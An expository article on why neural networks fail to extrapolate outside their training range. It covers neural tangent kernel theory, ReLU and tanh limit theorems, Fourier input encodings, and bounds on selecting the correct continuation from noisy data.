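# Why neural networks fail outside their training range, and whether Fourier input encodings help

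## What extrapolation is, and what a Fourier encoding does to an input

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the function's outputs match the answers in a set of examples. Trained networks usually do well on new inputs that resemble the examples and badly on inputs that lie beyond them. A network trained on the values of x² for x between −1 and 1 will give a good answer at 0.37 and usually a poor one at 3. One proposed remedy changes only the network's input, replacing the raw number x with sines and cosines of x. Engineers adopted this technique for a different purpose, so whether it also fixes extrapolation is a separate question.

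### Inside and outside the training range

The training range is the region of input space that the training examples come from; statisticians call it the support of the training distribution. Interpolation is prediction inside it and extrapolation is prediction outside it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, put this formally. Let g be the true function, f the trained model, D the training range and X the larger domain on which somebody wants predictions. Pick a probability distribution P over the part of X that lies outside D, and a loss function ℓ that scores a prediction against the truth. The extrapolation error of f is then

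$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),\,g(x))\big],$$

the average loss over inputs drawn from P. The interpolation error is the same average taken inside D.

Extrapolation error depends on the choice of P, so it means little unless we know how far P extends beyond the training range. Suppose the target is x², the training range is [−1, 1], and a model fits perfectly inside that range but follows the tangent line 2x − 1 beyond x = 1. There it misses the target by (x − 1)², so its squared loss is (x − 1)⁴. The same model has an extrapolation error of 0.2 with P uniform on [1, 2] and 3.2 with P uniform on [1, 3].

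*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) defines the error as Xu and colleagues do, with squared loss, but reports most results as the mean absolute error divided by the mean absolute size of the target, expressed as a percentage. A model that outputs zero everywhere scores 100% on that scale, so any model scoring above 100% does worse than that.

Definitions of extrapolation differ. Sarle (2002), in the Usenet *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 3 of 7*, called extrapolation "notoriously unreliable" and added that predicting within large holes in the training data may also count as extrapolation. Balestriero and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a new input counts as interpolation whenever it lies in the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex region containing every training point. New inputs with very many dimensions, such as images, almost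 never fall in the hull, so they concluded that networks always extrapolate. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) accepts the geometric argument but rejects that conclusion. With a single input variable, the hull is the interval from the smallest training input to the largest, and the definitions differ only over whether predicting within holes counts as extrapolation.

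### What a network can represent, and where

The simplest network, and the one most of the theory concerns, is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each of its units takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. With one input and one layer of units, the whole network is

$$f(x) = c + \sum_j v_j\,\sigma(w_j x + b_j),$$

where σ is the activation and the other letters are weights. Two activations recur in the literature on extrapolation. The ReLU, max(0, z), is zero for negative z and a straight line for positive z, so a sum of ReLUs is a chain of straight pieces joined at kinks. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a smooth S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 on one side and 1 on the other.

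Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) proved that a standard MLP can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy on a closed and bounded region if and only if its activation is not a polynomial. The region is fixed in advance, and this universal approximation theorem does not limit the network's output outside it.

Applying the theorem to a larger region does not guarantee extrapolation either. On [−10, 10], some setting of the weights closely approximates x². But a function that equals x² up to 1 and then falls towards −1000 is also continuous, so another setting approximates that function. Both settings fit training examples from [−1, 1]. The theorem covers which functions an MLP can represent, while extrapolation depends on which of them training produces.

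Xu and colleagues credit two 1992 papers, one by Barnard and Wessels and one by Haley and Soloway, with showing that MLPs extrapolate badly even on simple polynomials. Barnard and Wessels wrote about classifiers. Their paper, *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers*, responded to reports of odd behaviour in a diagnosis task, which they blamed on a mismatch between technique and application rather than a defect in the MLP.

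### Kernel regression, and why it describes some networks

To say which function training picks, theorists mostly lean on an older method, kernel regression. It starts from a kernel K(x, x'), a function that measures how alike two inputs are. The prediction at a new point x is a weighted sum of its similarities to the n training points:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,K(x, x_i).$$

The weights a_i are whatever makes f reproduce the training answers exactly, which is a matter of solving n linear equations.

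For example, let the training data be two points, with the answer 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1. Kernel regression with the kernel exp(−(x − x')²), which treats two inputs as similar only if they are close, gives the points weights of about 0.31 and 1.89. It predicts 1.71 at x = 0.5 but only 0.03 at x = 3, because 3 is far from both training points and both terms in the sum are nearly zero. With the kernel 1 + xx', the weights are 0 and 1, so f(x) = 1 + x, which gives 1.5 at x = 0.5 and 4 at x = 3. Both functions fit the training data exactly, but their predictions differ by about 0.2 at x = 0.5 and by almost 4 at x = 3. A learner's inductive bias determines which function it produces among those that fit the data equally well, and in kernel regression that bias comes entirely from the kernel.

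A network has a kernel too, though nobody writes it down beforehand. Suppose the network's output at training point x_i is too high by e_i. Gradient descent, the standard training method, shifts every weight θ_p slightly, by −η e_i ∂f(x_i)/∂θ_p, where η is the step size. Since every input shares the same weights, the output at any other point x moves as well, by approximately −η e_i K(x, x_i), with

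$$K(x, x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_p}.$$

This K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Two inputs are similar under the NTK if the same weight changes move the output at both. No training examples lie outside the training range, so predictions there change only as a side effect of fitting the examples inside it.

In an ordinary network K itself drifts as the weights change. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the drift vanishes as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide: K settles to a fixed function at the random start and stays there throughout training. The conditions are that the initial weights are independent Gaussian random numbers, that each layer divides its weighted sums by the square root of the width of the layer feeding it, and that the training steps are vanishingly small. Given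 a fixed K, and a network whose output starts near zero, all those small corrections add up to exactly the kernel regression formula above. Theorists call this setting the NTK regime. (The proof for the training phase also asks for a twice-differentiable activation, which tanh is and the ReLU is not. Jacot and colleagues thought that condition dispensable, and Xu and colleagues work with ReLU networks.)

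It is not settled how literally to take this for a real network. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, found excellent agreement between networks of practical size and their linearised versions. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that networks in practice often operate far from the limit, with a kernel that changes during training and becomes more aligned with the target function. Infinite width does not guarantee a fixed kernel either. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) explains that if the output is divided by the width H instead of by √H, the weights of an infinitely wide network move substantially, and no fixed kernel describes its training. So a theorem about extrapolation in the NTK regime is exact for an idealised network, but for the networks people actually train it is a prediction that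 can fail.

### Spectral bias, the problem Fourier encodings were for

The kernel picture also gives the speed of learning. The error on the training points is a sum of patterns, the eigenvectors of the matrix of values K(x_i, x_j). After t steps, each pattern has shrunk to roughly e^(−ηλt) of its initial size, where λ is its eigenvalue. When ηt = 5, less than 1% of a pattern with λ = 1 remains, compared with 95% of a pattern with λ = 0.01.

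For a plain MLP, the eigenvalues drop quickly as the patterns vary faster, so the network learns slow variation early and rapid variation late, or in practice never. This is called spectral bias, and it makes the fit worse inside the training range. In *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values* (2025), for example, an MLP on the raw input could not fit a sine with 24 cycles per unit of input, even over the region it trained on.

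Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, were after exactly this problem. They worked with networks that take a position, such as a pixel's coordinates, and return what is there, such as its colour. Such networks produced blurry pictures. The cure was to replace the coordinate with a list of sines and cosines before the network receives it. For a single input x, the Fourier encoding is

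$$\gamma(x) = \big(a_1\cos 2\pi b_1 x,\; a_1\sin 2\pi b_1 x,\;\dots,\; a_m\cos 2\pi b_m x,\; a_m\sin 2\pi b_m x\big).$$

The b_j are frequencies, in cycles per unit of x, and the a_j are amplitudes, which most users set to 1. In the NTK regime, the encoding gives the network a kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs, and the frequencies determine how fast that kernel can vary.

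There are three usual ways to choose the frequencies. If the target has one known period T, a single frequency b = 1/T is enough. Tancik and colleagues call the version with T = 1 the basic mapping, and it wraps the interval from 0 to 1 around a circle. If the period is unknown, one can use a series of frequencies, most often the powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), which is called positional encoding. Tancik and colleagues use a slightly more general series, σ^(j/m) for j from 0 to m − 1, which gives the powers of two when σ = 2^m. The third way is to draw the frequencies at random from a Gaussian with mean zero and tune its standard deviation on held-out data. They found that the standard deviation matters far more than the shape of the distribution. The network underfits if it is too small and overfits if it is too large.

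Fourier encodings gave a large gain on images. An MLP was trained on a regular grid holding a quarter of an image's pixels and tested on the rest. On images of text, its peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image fidelity, was 18.4 decibels with raw coordinates, 20.5 with the basic mapping, 27.6 with positional encoding and 30.5 with Gaussian frequencies. Gaussian frequencies therefore cut the squared error roughly sixteenfold compared with raw coordinates.

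Those test pixels all sit among training pixels, though. The coordinates ran from 0 to 1, and an image has nothing past its edge to predict. The experiment therefore tests only interpolation and does not show whether the same encoding helps beyond the training range.

### Three numbers, encoded by hand

In this example, the training range is the interval from 0 up to 1. The table shows the encodings of two inputs inside that range, 0.10 and 0.35, and one outside it, 1.10. Each cell holds a cosine and a sine, with all amplitudes equal to 1. The frequencies 0.83 and 1.37 stand in for random draws.

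| x | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 0.83 | b = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | (0.81, 0.59) | (0.31, 0.95) | (0.87, 0.50) | (0.65, 0.76) |
| 0.35 | (−0.59, 0.81) | (−0.31, −0.95) | (−0.25, 0.97) | (−0.99, 0.13) |
| 1.10 | (0.81, 0.59) | (0.31, 0.95) | (0.85, −0.52) | (−1.00, −0.04) |

With frequency 1, the codes for 0.10 and 1.10 are identical. Adding frequencies 2, 4 or 8 does not separate them, because every whole-number frequency completes a whole number of cycles between the two inputs. A network that receives only these codes must give the same output at both inputs, whatever its weights. If the target has period 1, that output is as accurate at 1.10 as at 0.10, and extrapolation becomes interpolation. If the target is x², a network that correctly outputs 0.01 at 0.10 gives a bounded but wrong prediction at 1.10, where it again outputs 0.01 and the true value is 1.21.

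With the frequencies 0.83 and 1.37, by contrast, the code returns to its starting value only after 100 units of x, and with truly random frequencies it almost never returns exactly. The four numbers that encode 1.10 all lie between −1 and 1, but no training input produces that combination. The network's response to it depends on coverage, meaning how much of the encoded space the training examples fill. The single-frequency code has full coverage here because inputs from 0 to 1 go all the way around the circle.

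In 1993, in the Usenet thread *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Choy asked how anyone could be sure that a network trained on cos x between −π and π would still give cos x outside that range. If the network receives (cos x, sin x) instead of x, the task is trivial because the first input is the answer. But whoever chose that encoding already knew the period, which is most of what the network had to learn.

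A Fourier encoding is always bounded, but it is periodic only when its frequencies share a common period. Bounded means that its values stay within fixed limits however large x grows, and periodic means that they repeat exactly at a regular interval. The function tanh(x) is bounded but not periodic. It is 0.995 at x = 3 and 0.9999 at x = 5, so it gives large positive inputs nearly the same value, and it never repeats. The function x + sin x is neither bounded nor periodic. Its sine term repeats every 2π, but the whole function rises by 2π each time, so the error of any bounded prediction grows without limit as x increases.

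## Proofs about networks fed the raw input

Two ReLU units are enough to fit x² at three points. The function

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

equals 0 at x = 0, 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2. At x = 10 it gives 10 + 18 = 28, where the true value is 100. The function has kinks at 0 and 1. To the right of 1 both units are on, meaning that their weighted sums are positive, so f follows the line 3x − 2 from there to infinity. Its slope of 3 is the sum of the two units' weights, 1 and 2.

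Any network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLUs becomes linear far enough from zero in either direction. Let w_j be the input weight of unit j and v_j its output weight. Far to the right, only the units with positive w_j are on, so the slope is the sum of v_j w_j over those units. Far to the left, it is the same sum over the units with negative w_j. Adding units can move the last kink outwards, but the network is still linear beyond it. For example, ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2) + … + 2 ReLU(x − 9) matches x² at every whole number from 0 to 10, but at x = 20 it gives 290 instead of 400.

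### The limits of ReLU and tanh networks

Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved a version of this for networks of any fixed depth and width, with any number of inputs. Pick a direction u, a vector of length 1, and move away from the origin along it, so that the input is tu with t growing. Then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big\|f_{\mathrm{ReLU}}(tu) - tW_u u - b_u\big\| = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lim_{t\to\infty}\big\|f_{\tanh}(tu) - v_u\big\| = 0.$$

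The matrix W_u and the vectors b_u and v_u depend on the direction and the network's weights, but not on the distance t. So along any direction, a ReLU network tends to a linear function and a tanh network tends to a constant.

Both proofs use induction over the layers. In a ReLU network, each weighted sum in the first layer is a straight-line function of t. Past some distance its sign stays the same, so the ReLU either passes the line on unchanged or outputs zero. The next layer therefore receives only straight lines, and its weighted sums are straight lines too, so the argument repeats up to the output. In a tanh network, each first-layer sum is either constant or tends to plus or minus infinity, so its tanh converges to a fixed value. The inputs to each later layer then converge, and so do its outputs.

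A sine wave neither settles at a constant nor approaches a line, so neither kind of network can continue one indefinitely. The same holds for every other periodic function except a constant. Only the activation's behaviour at large inputs enters the proofs, and Ziyin and colleagues extend the conclusion to relatives of the ReLU such as Swish and Leaky ReLU. (Their own remedy was an activation with a periodic part.)

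These theorems hold for every setting of the weights, so a larger training set or a better optimiser cannot avoid them. But they set no distance at which the network must start to fail. A wide enough ReLU network can follow a sine for a thousand cycles before its last kink and still satisfy the theorem. Most people who extrapolate want predictions somewhat beyond the training range, and the limit at infinity does not determine how accurate those are.

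A tanh network's outputs are bounded even with the raw input, but they can still be wrong. On a sine, its error stays bounded although its prediction is a flat line. On x², its error grows without limit. A ReLU network whose final slope is not zero has unbounded error on both.

### How soon a trained ReLU network straightens

How far from the origin a ReLU network becomes nearly linear depends on the weights that training produces. Xu and colleagues analyzed this for a ReLU network with one hidden layer in the NTK regime, where training amounts to kernel regression with a fixed kernel. Their Theorem 1 shows that the slope between two points on the same ray, at distances t and t + h from the origin, tends to a constant β_u as t grows. This constant depends on the training data and the direction of the ray. A distance of order 1/ε is enough to bring the slope within ε of β_u.

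The proof starts from the kernel sum f(x) = Σ a_i K(x, x_i). Training fixes the numbers a_i, so x enters only through K, and the question becomes how K(x, x_i) behaves when x is far away. Append a 1 to every input, writing x̂ = (x, 1), so that the constant b_j in each hidden unit becomes an ordinary weight on that extra coordinate. A unit with weights w is on when w·x̂ is positive. Averaging over random Gaussian w gives, up to a constant factor that cancels out of the predictions,

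$$K(x,x') = \|\hat x\|\,\|\hat x'\|\;h(\theta),\qquad h(\theta)=\frac{2(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta+\sin\theta}{2\pi},$$

where θ is the angle between x̂ and x̂'. The value of h is 1 when the two inputs point the same way and 0.16 when they are at right angles.

Now let x = tu. The extended input x̂ = (tu, 1) has length √(t² + 1), which is almost exactly t. Its direction differs from the limiting direction (u, 0) by an angle of arctan(1/t), which is less than 1/t radians (5.7 degrees at t = 10 and 0.57 degrees at t = 100). So the angle between x̂ and each training input is also within 1/t of its final value. Once these angles have effectively stopped changing, each term of the kernel sum is a fixed number times the length of x̂, so the sum grows linearly with t.

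Xu and colleagues derive the rate by tracking when hidden units switch on or off. The fraction of units whose state at distance t still differs from their final state is arctan(1/t)/π, which is 3.2% at t = 10 and 0.32% at t = 100. Units already in their final state contribute a constant slope. Between t and t + h, the fraction of units that switch is proportional to h/(t(t + h)), and each can change the slope by an amount proportional to t/h. The product is proportional to 1/(t + h), so the total change in slope shrinks at the same rate as the angle.

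The numbers are easy to work out for a small case. Take the average prediction of infinitely wide networks that train on three examples of x², at −1, 0 and 1. Solving the three equations gives the examples weights of 1.50, −2.73 and 1.50, and the kernel sum then gives these predictions:

| x | x² | prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.55 |
| 10 | 100 | 8.10 |
| 20 | 400 | 16.04 |

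The training range ended at x = 1, and between x = 2 and x = 3 the slope is already 0.783, within 2% of its final value of 0.795. In this example the slope settles faster than the theorem guarantees.

An older, simpler argument for straight lines is that a ReLU network of finite size has finitely many linear pieces, so the outermost piece must extend forever. That argument puts no limit on where the outermost piece begins, and it applies equally to a network with random weights. Theorem 1 describes the function that training selects and gives the rate at which it approaches a straight line. It also covers infinitely wide networks, for which the older argument fails. The function in the table has no last kink, and outside the training points it is a smooth curve that bends less and less.

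The constant in front of 1/ε in the theorem depends on the training data and the direction, so there is no universal distance at which a network becomes nearly linear. The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, though Xu and colleagues suggest that the technique may extend to deeper ones. Still, the theorem implies that a ReLU network can match a target far outside its training range only if the target is nearly linear along each ray from the origin. The sum |x₁| + |x₂| meets this condition because it is linear along every ray, even though it has creases, but squares, cosines and square roots do not.

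### When the straight line is the right one

If the target is linear, a straight continuation could be exactly right. In Xu and colleagues' Theorem 2, the target is g(x) = β·x and the training range contains a connected set that meets every ray from the origin. Under these conditions, in the NTK regime, the predictions of a ReLU network with one hidden layer converge in probability to β·x everywhere as the number of examples grows.

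The condition is stricter than the one for ordinary linear regression, as the case of a single input variable shows. Without the constants b_j, each hidden unit is on either for all positive inputs or for all negative ones, so the network's graph is two straight pieces that meet at the origin, each with its own slope. Positive training inputs determine only the slope on the positive side. An infinitely wide network trained on y = x at positive inputs alone will predict 0, on average, for every negative input, whereas linear regression would learn y = x from a single example.

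The proof begins with an ideal data set of 2d examples, made up of d inputs at right angles to each other and their negatives, where d is the number of input variables. Kernel regression finds the function of smallest norm that fits the data, and for these examples that function gives every hidden unit the same combined coefficient, 2β. Any input turns on exactly half of the units, so the total is β·x.

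A random sample will not contain the ideal set, but it will probably contain a set close to it. If we split the n examples into blocks of 2d, each block has some positive chance of landing near an ideal set, so the chance that none of them does is at most δ^(n/2d) for some δ below 1. Similar training sets produce similar kernels and therefore similar predictions.

This proof leaves out the constants b_j, which the proof of Theorem 1 includes, and the omission matters. With the constants, every training input x becomes x̂ = (x, 1), and because the last coordinate is always 1, the extended inputs can never point in all directions. Computed from the kernel above, the final slope of an infinitely wide network with constants is 0.59 instead of 1 after training on y = x at −1 and 1. With examples at −10 and 10, it is 0.96. So for networks with constants, which is nearly all of them, covering every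 direction is not quite enough. The training range must also be wide compared with the constant input of 1.

### Growth without limit

Theorem 1 does not rule out a final slope of zero, in which case the predictions would stay bounded. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, showed that one cannot count on this. Their Theorem 3.1 covers infinitely wide, fully connected networks of any depth. The activation must satisfy φ(λx) = λⁿφ(x) for every positive λ, with n greater than 0.5. The ReLU does so with n = 1, because doubling its input doubles its output. For any such network there is a finite training set with which, after training to convergence,

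$$\sup_x\,\big|\mathbb{E}[f(x)]\big| = \infty,$$

where the expectation is over the random initial weights.

The reason is that, with L layers and x' fixed, the kernel K(x, x') grows roughly as the length of x to the power n^L. This growth is linear at any depth for ReLU networks, where n = 1, but two layers with a squared ReLU, where n = 2, give a fourth power. The prediction is a weighted sum of these growing terms, which could cancel. Ziomek and colleagues choose training inputs that all make acute angles with one another, and show that the terms then do not cancel along at least one direction among those inputs.

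The theorem proves that some training sets cause this growth, but not all do. If every target is zero, for example, the average prediction is zero everywhere. The theorem concerns the average over random starts, not one particular network. It does not apply to tanh, which is consistent with the constant limit that Ziyin and colleagues proved. Even a simple training set can cause the growth. In the three-example fit to x² in the table, the average prediction grows by about 0.8 for every unit of x. Ziomek and colleagues also prove that a single layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a fixed mean and spread, removes the growth.

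### Quadratic behaviour near the origin

Every result so far places the training data around or near the origin and the test point far away. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) studies the reverse case, where all the training inputs move off to infinity in one direction and the test point stays near the origin. The training and test inputs are as far apart as before, but the two cases are not equivalent under translation because the ReLU kernel is not stationary. Adding the same vector to x and x' changes the angle between x̂ and x̂', which changes the kernel.

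Kim's theorem applies to a ReLU network with one hidden layer in the NTK regime. In the limit, the prediction near the origin is quadratic along any direction, with all derivatives above the second vanishing. This does not contradict the theorem of Xu and colleagues, which is about points far from the origin.

A one-dimensional case makes the claim concrete and also qualifies it. Put a single training example at −T and let T go to infinity. The kernel formula above then makes the prediction proportional to

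$$1-\pi x+2x\arctan x .$$

Close to 0, arctan x is nearly x, so there is a quadratic term, 2x². The next term is −(2/3)x⁴, so the fourth derivative at the origin is −16 rather than 0, as it would be for an exact quadratic. "Quadratic" is therefore accurate here only as an approximation close to the origin. The second derivative, 4/(1 + x²)², is 4 at the origin, 1 at x = 1 and 0.0004 at x = 10.

So the function bends once. It is nearly straight on the left, curves as it crosses the origin, and flattens out on the right. The bend is at the origin because the kinks are concentrated there, with half of the hidden units having their kink between −1 and 1 under Gaussian starting weights. Kim's result does not help anyone who wants a raw-input network to continue x². It does show that whether ReLU networks extrapolate linearly depends on where the origin lies, and that the function can curve between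 the training data and a test point if the origin is between them.

### Do real networks follow their infinite-width kernel?

The theorems of Xu and colleagues, Ziomek and colleagues, and Kim assume that the kernel stays fixed while the network trains. Ziyin and colleagues proved their limits without this assumption, so the predictions of a ReLU network of ordinary size are certain to become linear eventually. We can only predict how soon this happens, what the slope is, and whether the network extrapolates a linear target correctly from the infinitely wide case.

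The premise that the kernel stays fixed during training can fail badly in a very small network. The network f(x) = vwx has the kernel (v² + w²)xx'. If both weights start at 0.1, training on the single example f(1) = 1 brings them to 1, and the kernel grows a hundredfold, from 0.02xx' to 2xx'. Greater width suppresses this drift, and Lee and colleagues found that practical widths can be enough. By contrast, Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, hold that in modern practice the equivalence with a fixed kernel fails at finite width. They point out that the best trained networks beat their fixed-kernel counterparts by wide margins.

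They work instead with a kernel that is allowed to change. Write K_s for the NTK computed from the weights at training time s. Adding up the changes that infinitely small gradient steps make to the output at x, from time 0 to time S, gives

$$f_S(x) = f_0(x) - \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\int_0^S K_s(x,x_n)\,\ell'_n(s)\,ds,$$

where ℓ'_n(s) is the derivative of the loss on example n with respect to the network's output. For squared loss it is twice the current error on that example. The formula is exact for any differentiable model and any width, as long as training follows the gradient continuously. Its proof is a single use of the chain rule.

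Pedro Domingos published this formula in 2020. According to Guo and colleagues, he concluded that every model trained by gradient descent behaves approximately as a kernel machine, the family of models that includes kernel regression. The dispute is over whether the formula supports that conclusion.

If K_s never changes, it does, because the result is then ordinary kernel regression plus the starting function. If K_s changes, one can still define a path kernel, the integral of K_s(x, x_n) over the whole of training, and write the prediction as a weighted sum of path kernels. But the weights are then

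$$a_n(x) = -\frac1N\,\frac{\int_0^S K_s(x,x_n)\,\ell'_n(s)\,ds}{\int_0^S K_s(x,x_n)\,ds},$$

and they depend on x. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this difference from conventional kernel methods themselves. It is a serious one. Once the weights may depend on the test input, any function whatever has this form: with a single training example, a(x) = f(x)/K(x, x₁) will do wherever the kernel is not zero. The path kernel also depends on the training run, so nobody can write it down beforehand and ask how it behaves far from the data. The proofs of Xu and colleagues and of Ziomek and colleagues do exactly that with the fixed kernel.

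The formula itself survives the objection. A training example affects the prediction at x only if K_s(x, x_n) is nonzero at some point in training, which can happen even when the two inputs are far apart. Guo and colleagues see this as a kind of memory, in which the weights store the training examples and a test input retrieves them by similarity of gradients. That reading seems fair, and it is a weaker claim than calling the network a "kernel machine" in the usual sense. It doesn't determine how the network extrapolates unless we know how K_s behaves.

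Guo and colleagues also analyse more realistic training, which uses random batches and finite steps. For stochastic gradient descent, they show that the average prediction follows the same formula up to an error proportional to the step size η. With momentum, the formula also weights gradients by a factor that decays exponentially with their age. The optimisers RMSprop and Adam rescale the directions in which the kernel compares gradients, and for Adam the error is of order √η. All of these results require a smooth network. A ReLU network is smooth only between the points where its units switch, and the proofs do not cover what happens when training crosses them. The finite-width theory therefore covers tanh networks but not the ReLU networks that Xu and colleagues studied.

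One of their experiments illustrates the formula outside the training range. They trained a network of six ReLU units on the line y = 2x + 1, using 100 inputs from 0 to 1.98. Each unit switches on at a threshold, and in one run all six thresholds started at 1. Every unit was on for part of the data, and the test loss fell steadily. In another run, one threshold started at 2, just past the last training input. That unit was off for every example, so its gradients were all zero and training never changed it. Beyond x = 2 it switched on and added a slope left over from its random initialization, and the test loss stayed higher than in the first run.

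Guo and colleagues detect such cases with a rank gap. They count the independent directions among the gradients at the training inputs, then count again with the test inputs included. If the number rises, the network's outputs on the test inputs depend on weights, or combinations of weights, that training never adjusted.

A rank gap is a useful warning, but a network can also extrapolate badly without one. This happens when the training inputs of the two-unit network with kinks at 0 and 1 fill the interval from 0 to 2. Past the last kink, the gradient changes linearly with x, so the gradient at 10 is a linear combination of the gradients at 1.5 and 2. There is therefore no rank gap at 10, but the network still predicts 28 for x² there, when the true value is 100.

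Their main theorem on generalisation has a related limit. It shows that the error remaining after convergence is close to the patterns that the kernel cannot alter. But it measures that error over the distribution that the training examples came from, so it does not bound the extrapolation error.

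## Proofs that the training data cannot choose the continuation

Near zero, the sine is hard to tell apart from its degree-9 Taylor polynomial,

$$p(x) = x - \frac{x^3}{3!} + \frac{x^5}{5!} - \frac{x^7}{7!} + \frac{x^9}{9!}.$$

Between −π and π the two never differ by more than 0.007. Past π they separate quickly:

| x | sin x | p(x) |
|---|---|---|
| π/2 | 1 | 1.000004 |
| π | 0 | 0.007 |
| 3π/2 | −1 | −0.44 |
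| 2π | 0 | 11.9 |
| 3π | 0 | 796 |

If the training range is [−π, π] and the answers are slightly noisy, either function fits, and the examples give almost no reason to predict 0 at 3π rather than 796. The choice has to come from the learner's inductive bias. A ReLU network's bias would lead to neither function, because its predictions eventually follow a straight line.

x² has the same problem as the sine, because another function matches it up to 1 and then falls towards −1000. In general, if b is the upper edge of the training range, adding r·max(0, x − b) to a fitted function gives another function that fits the training data exactly as well, for any slope r. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, makes the corresponding argument about scientific theories inferred from observations. When the data occupy only a thin part of the space of possible inputs, they do not determine how functions from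 a rich class behave elsewhere unless somebody adds constraints, and more observations of the same kind do not help.

### How often any rule can pick the right function

Aguilar and colleagues call two functions observationally equivalent on the training range, to within ε, if their root-mean-square difference over the training inputs is at most ε. They report a difference of 0.0016 between the sine and p.

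Now suppose that one of two such functions is the truth, and that each of the n training answers carries independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. A selection rule looks at the examples and names one of the two. Proposition 1 states that, for every possible rule,

$$\min_{k\in\{1,2\}} \Pr[\text{the rule names } k \text{ when } k \text{ is true}] \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2s}\right),$$

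where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The minimum matters. A rule that always names the sine is right every time if the sine is true and never right if p is true, so its worst case is zero. Tossing a coin gives one half.

The proof treats the n answers as a single point in n-dimensional space. Noise scatters this point around the centre (sin x₁, …, sin xₙ) if the sine is true, and around the centre (p(x₁), …, p(xₙ)) if p is true. The rule with the highest average success probability over the two cases picks the function whose centre is closer, which is the one with the smaller squared error on the training data. It fails when the noise towards the wrong centre exceeds S/2, where S is the distance between the centres, so it succeeds with probability Φ(S/2s). Any rule's success probability in its worse case is at most its average over the two cases, which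 is at most Φ(S/2s). Over random inputs, S² is at most nε² on average. Because Φ(S/2s) is a concave function of S², averaging over the inputs gives the bound.

With n = 100, ε = 0.01 and s = 0.1, the argument of Φ is 10 × 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.5, and the bound is 69%. So any rule is wrong at least 31% of the time for at least one of the two functions. For the sine and p with s = 0.1, the bound is 55% with 200 examples and does not reach 95% until n is about 42,000. If the two functions agree exactly on the training range, as in the construction with max(0, r(x − b)), then ε = 0 and the bound is 50% for any amount of data and any noise.

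When ε is not zero, the bound weakens as the noise falls. Reducing s from 0.1 to 0.01 in the first example raises the bound to Φ(5), which is 0.9999997. The bound then excludes practically nothing, and a careful comparison of squared errors can separate the candidates. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that their own sine experiments fall in the low-noise case. Proposition 1 therefore applies to noisy data and nearby candidates, and it does not prove that extrapolation is impossible.

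### Cross-validation, and a strip outside the range

Most people choose between models by cross-validation. They divide the training examples into, say, five parts, fit each candidate to four of them, score it on the fifth, and rotate until every part has served as the test. Scoring on examples left out of the fitting guards against overfitting, but those examples still come from the training range. The result depends only on the same n examples, so Proposition 1 covers cross-validation and any other comparison of training loss or held-out loss.

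Aguilar and colleagues tested it on 200 examples of sin x from [−π, 0], with noise of 0.01. They fitted four linear models by least squares: one on the Fourier encoding (sin x, cos x), one on powers of x up to 7, one on powers up to 9, and one on the raw input. In 300 trials, five-fold cross-validation selected the Fourier encoding 244 times, or 81.3%. It selected the degree-7 polynomial 37 times and the degree-9 polynomial 19 times.

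The 81% success rate stayed near 80% as the noise varied from 0.001 to 1, which would be odd if cross-validation were detecting the sine. A short calculation suggests why. The bound for the Taylor polynomial in this experiment is 87%, too weak to matter much. But the competing models could adjust their coefficients, and the best degree-7 polynomial on [−π, 0] stays within 0.00001 of the sine. The bound for that pair is 50.1%, and only 51% even at noise of 0.001, so no rule can do much better than chance at telling them apart. The Fourier encoding wins most trials because it has far fewer coefficients than the polynomials, so it fits less of the noise and scores slightly better on held-out examples. If the data had come from the polynomial, cross-validation would have chosen the Fourier encoding just as often and been wrong about 80% of the time.

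As a remedy, Aguilar and colleagues propose scoring the candidates on a strip just outside the training range. They trained the same four models on [−π, 0], scored them on 100 further examples from [0, π], and kept the one with the lowest error, which was the Fourier encoding in all 300 trials.

How wide must the strip be? Suppose the two candidates move apart by at least r for every unit beyond the edge. At distance u their gap is at least ru, and over a strip of width δ the mean of (ru)² is r²δ²/3. The root-mean-square gap on the strip is then at least rδ/√3, which reaches ε when

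$$\delta \ge \frac{\sqrt{3}\,\varepsilon}{r}.$$

With ε = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the strip must be at least 0.17 wide. This is a low standard, because it only requires the gap on the strip to match the largest gap allowed inside the range. If the gap is exactly 0.01, the best rule succeeds only 69% of the time with 100 strip examples and noise of 0.1. Reaching 95% requires a strip 0.57 wide if the gap grows at the same rate.

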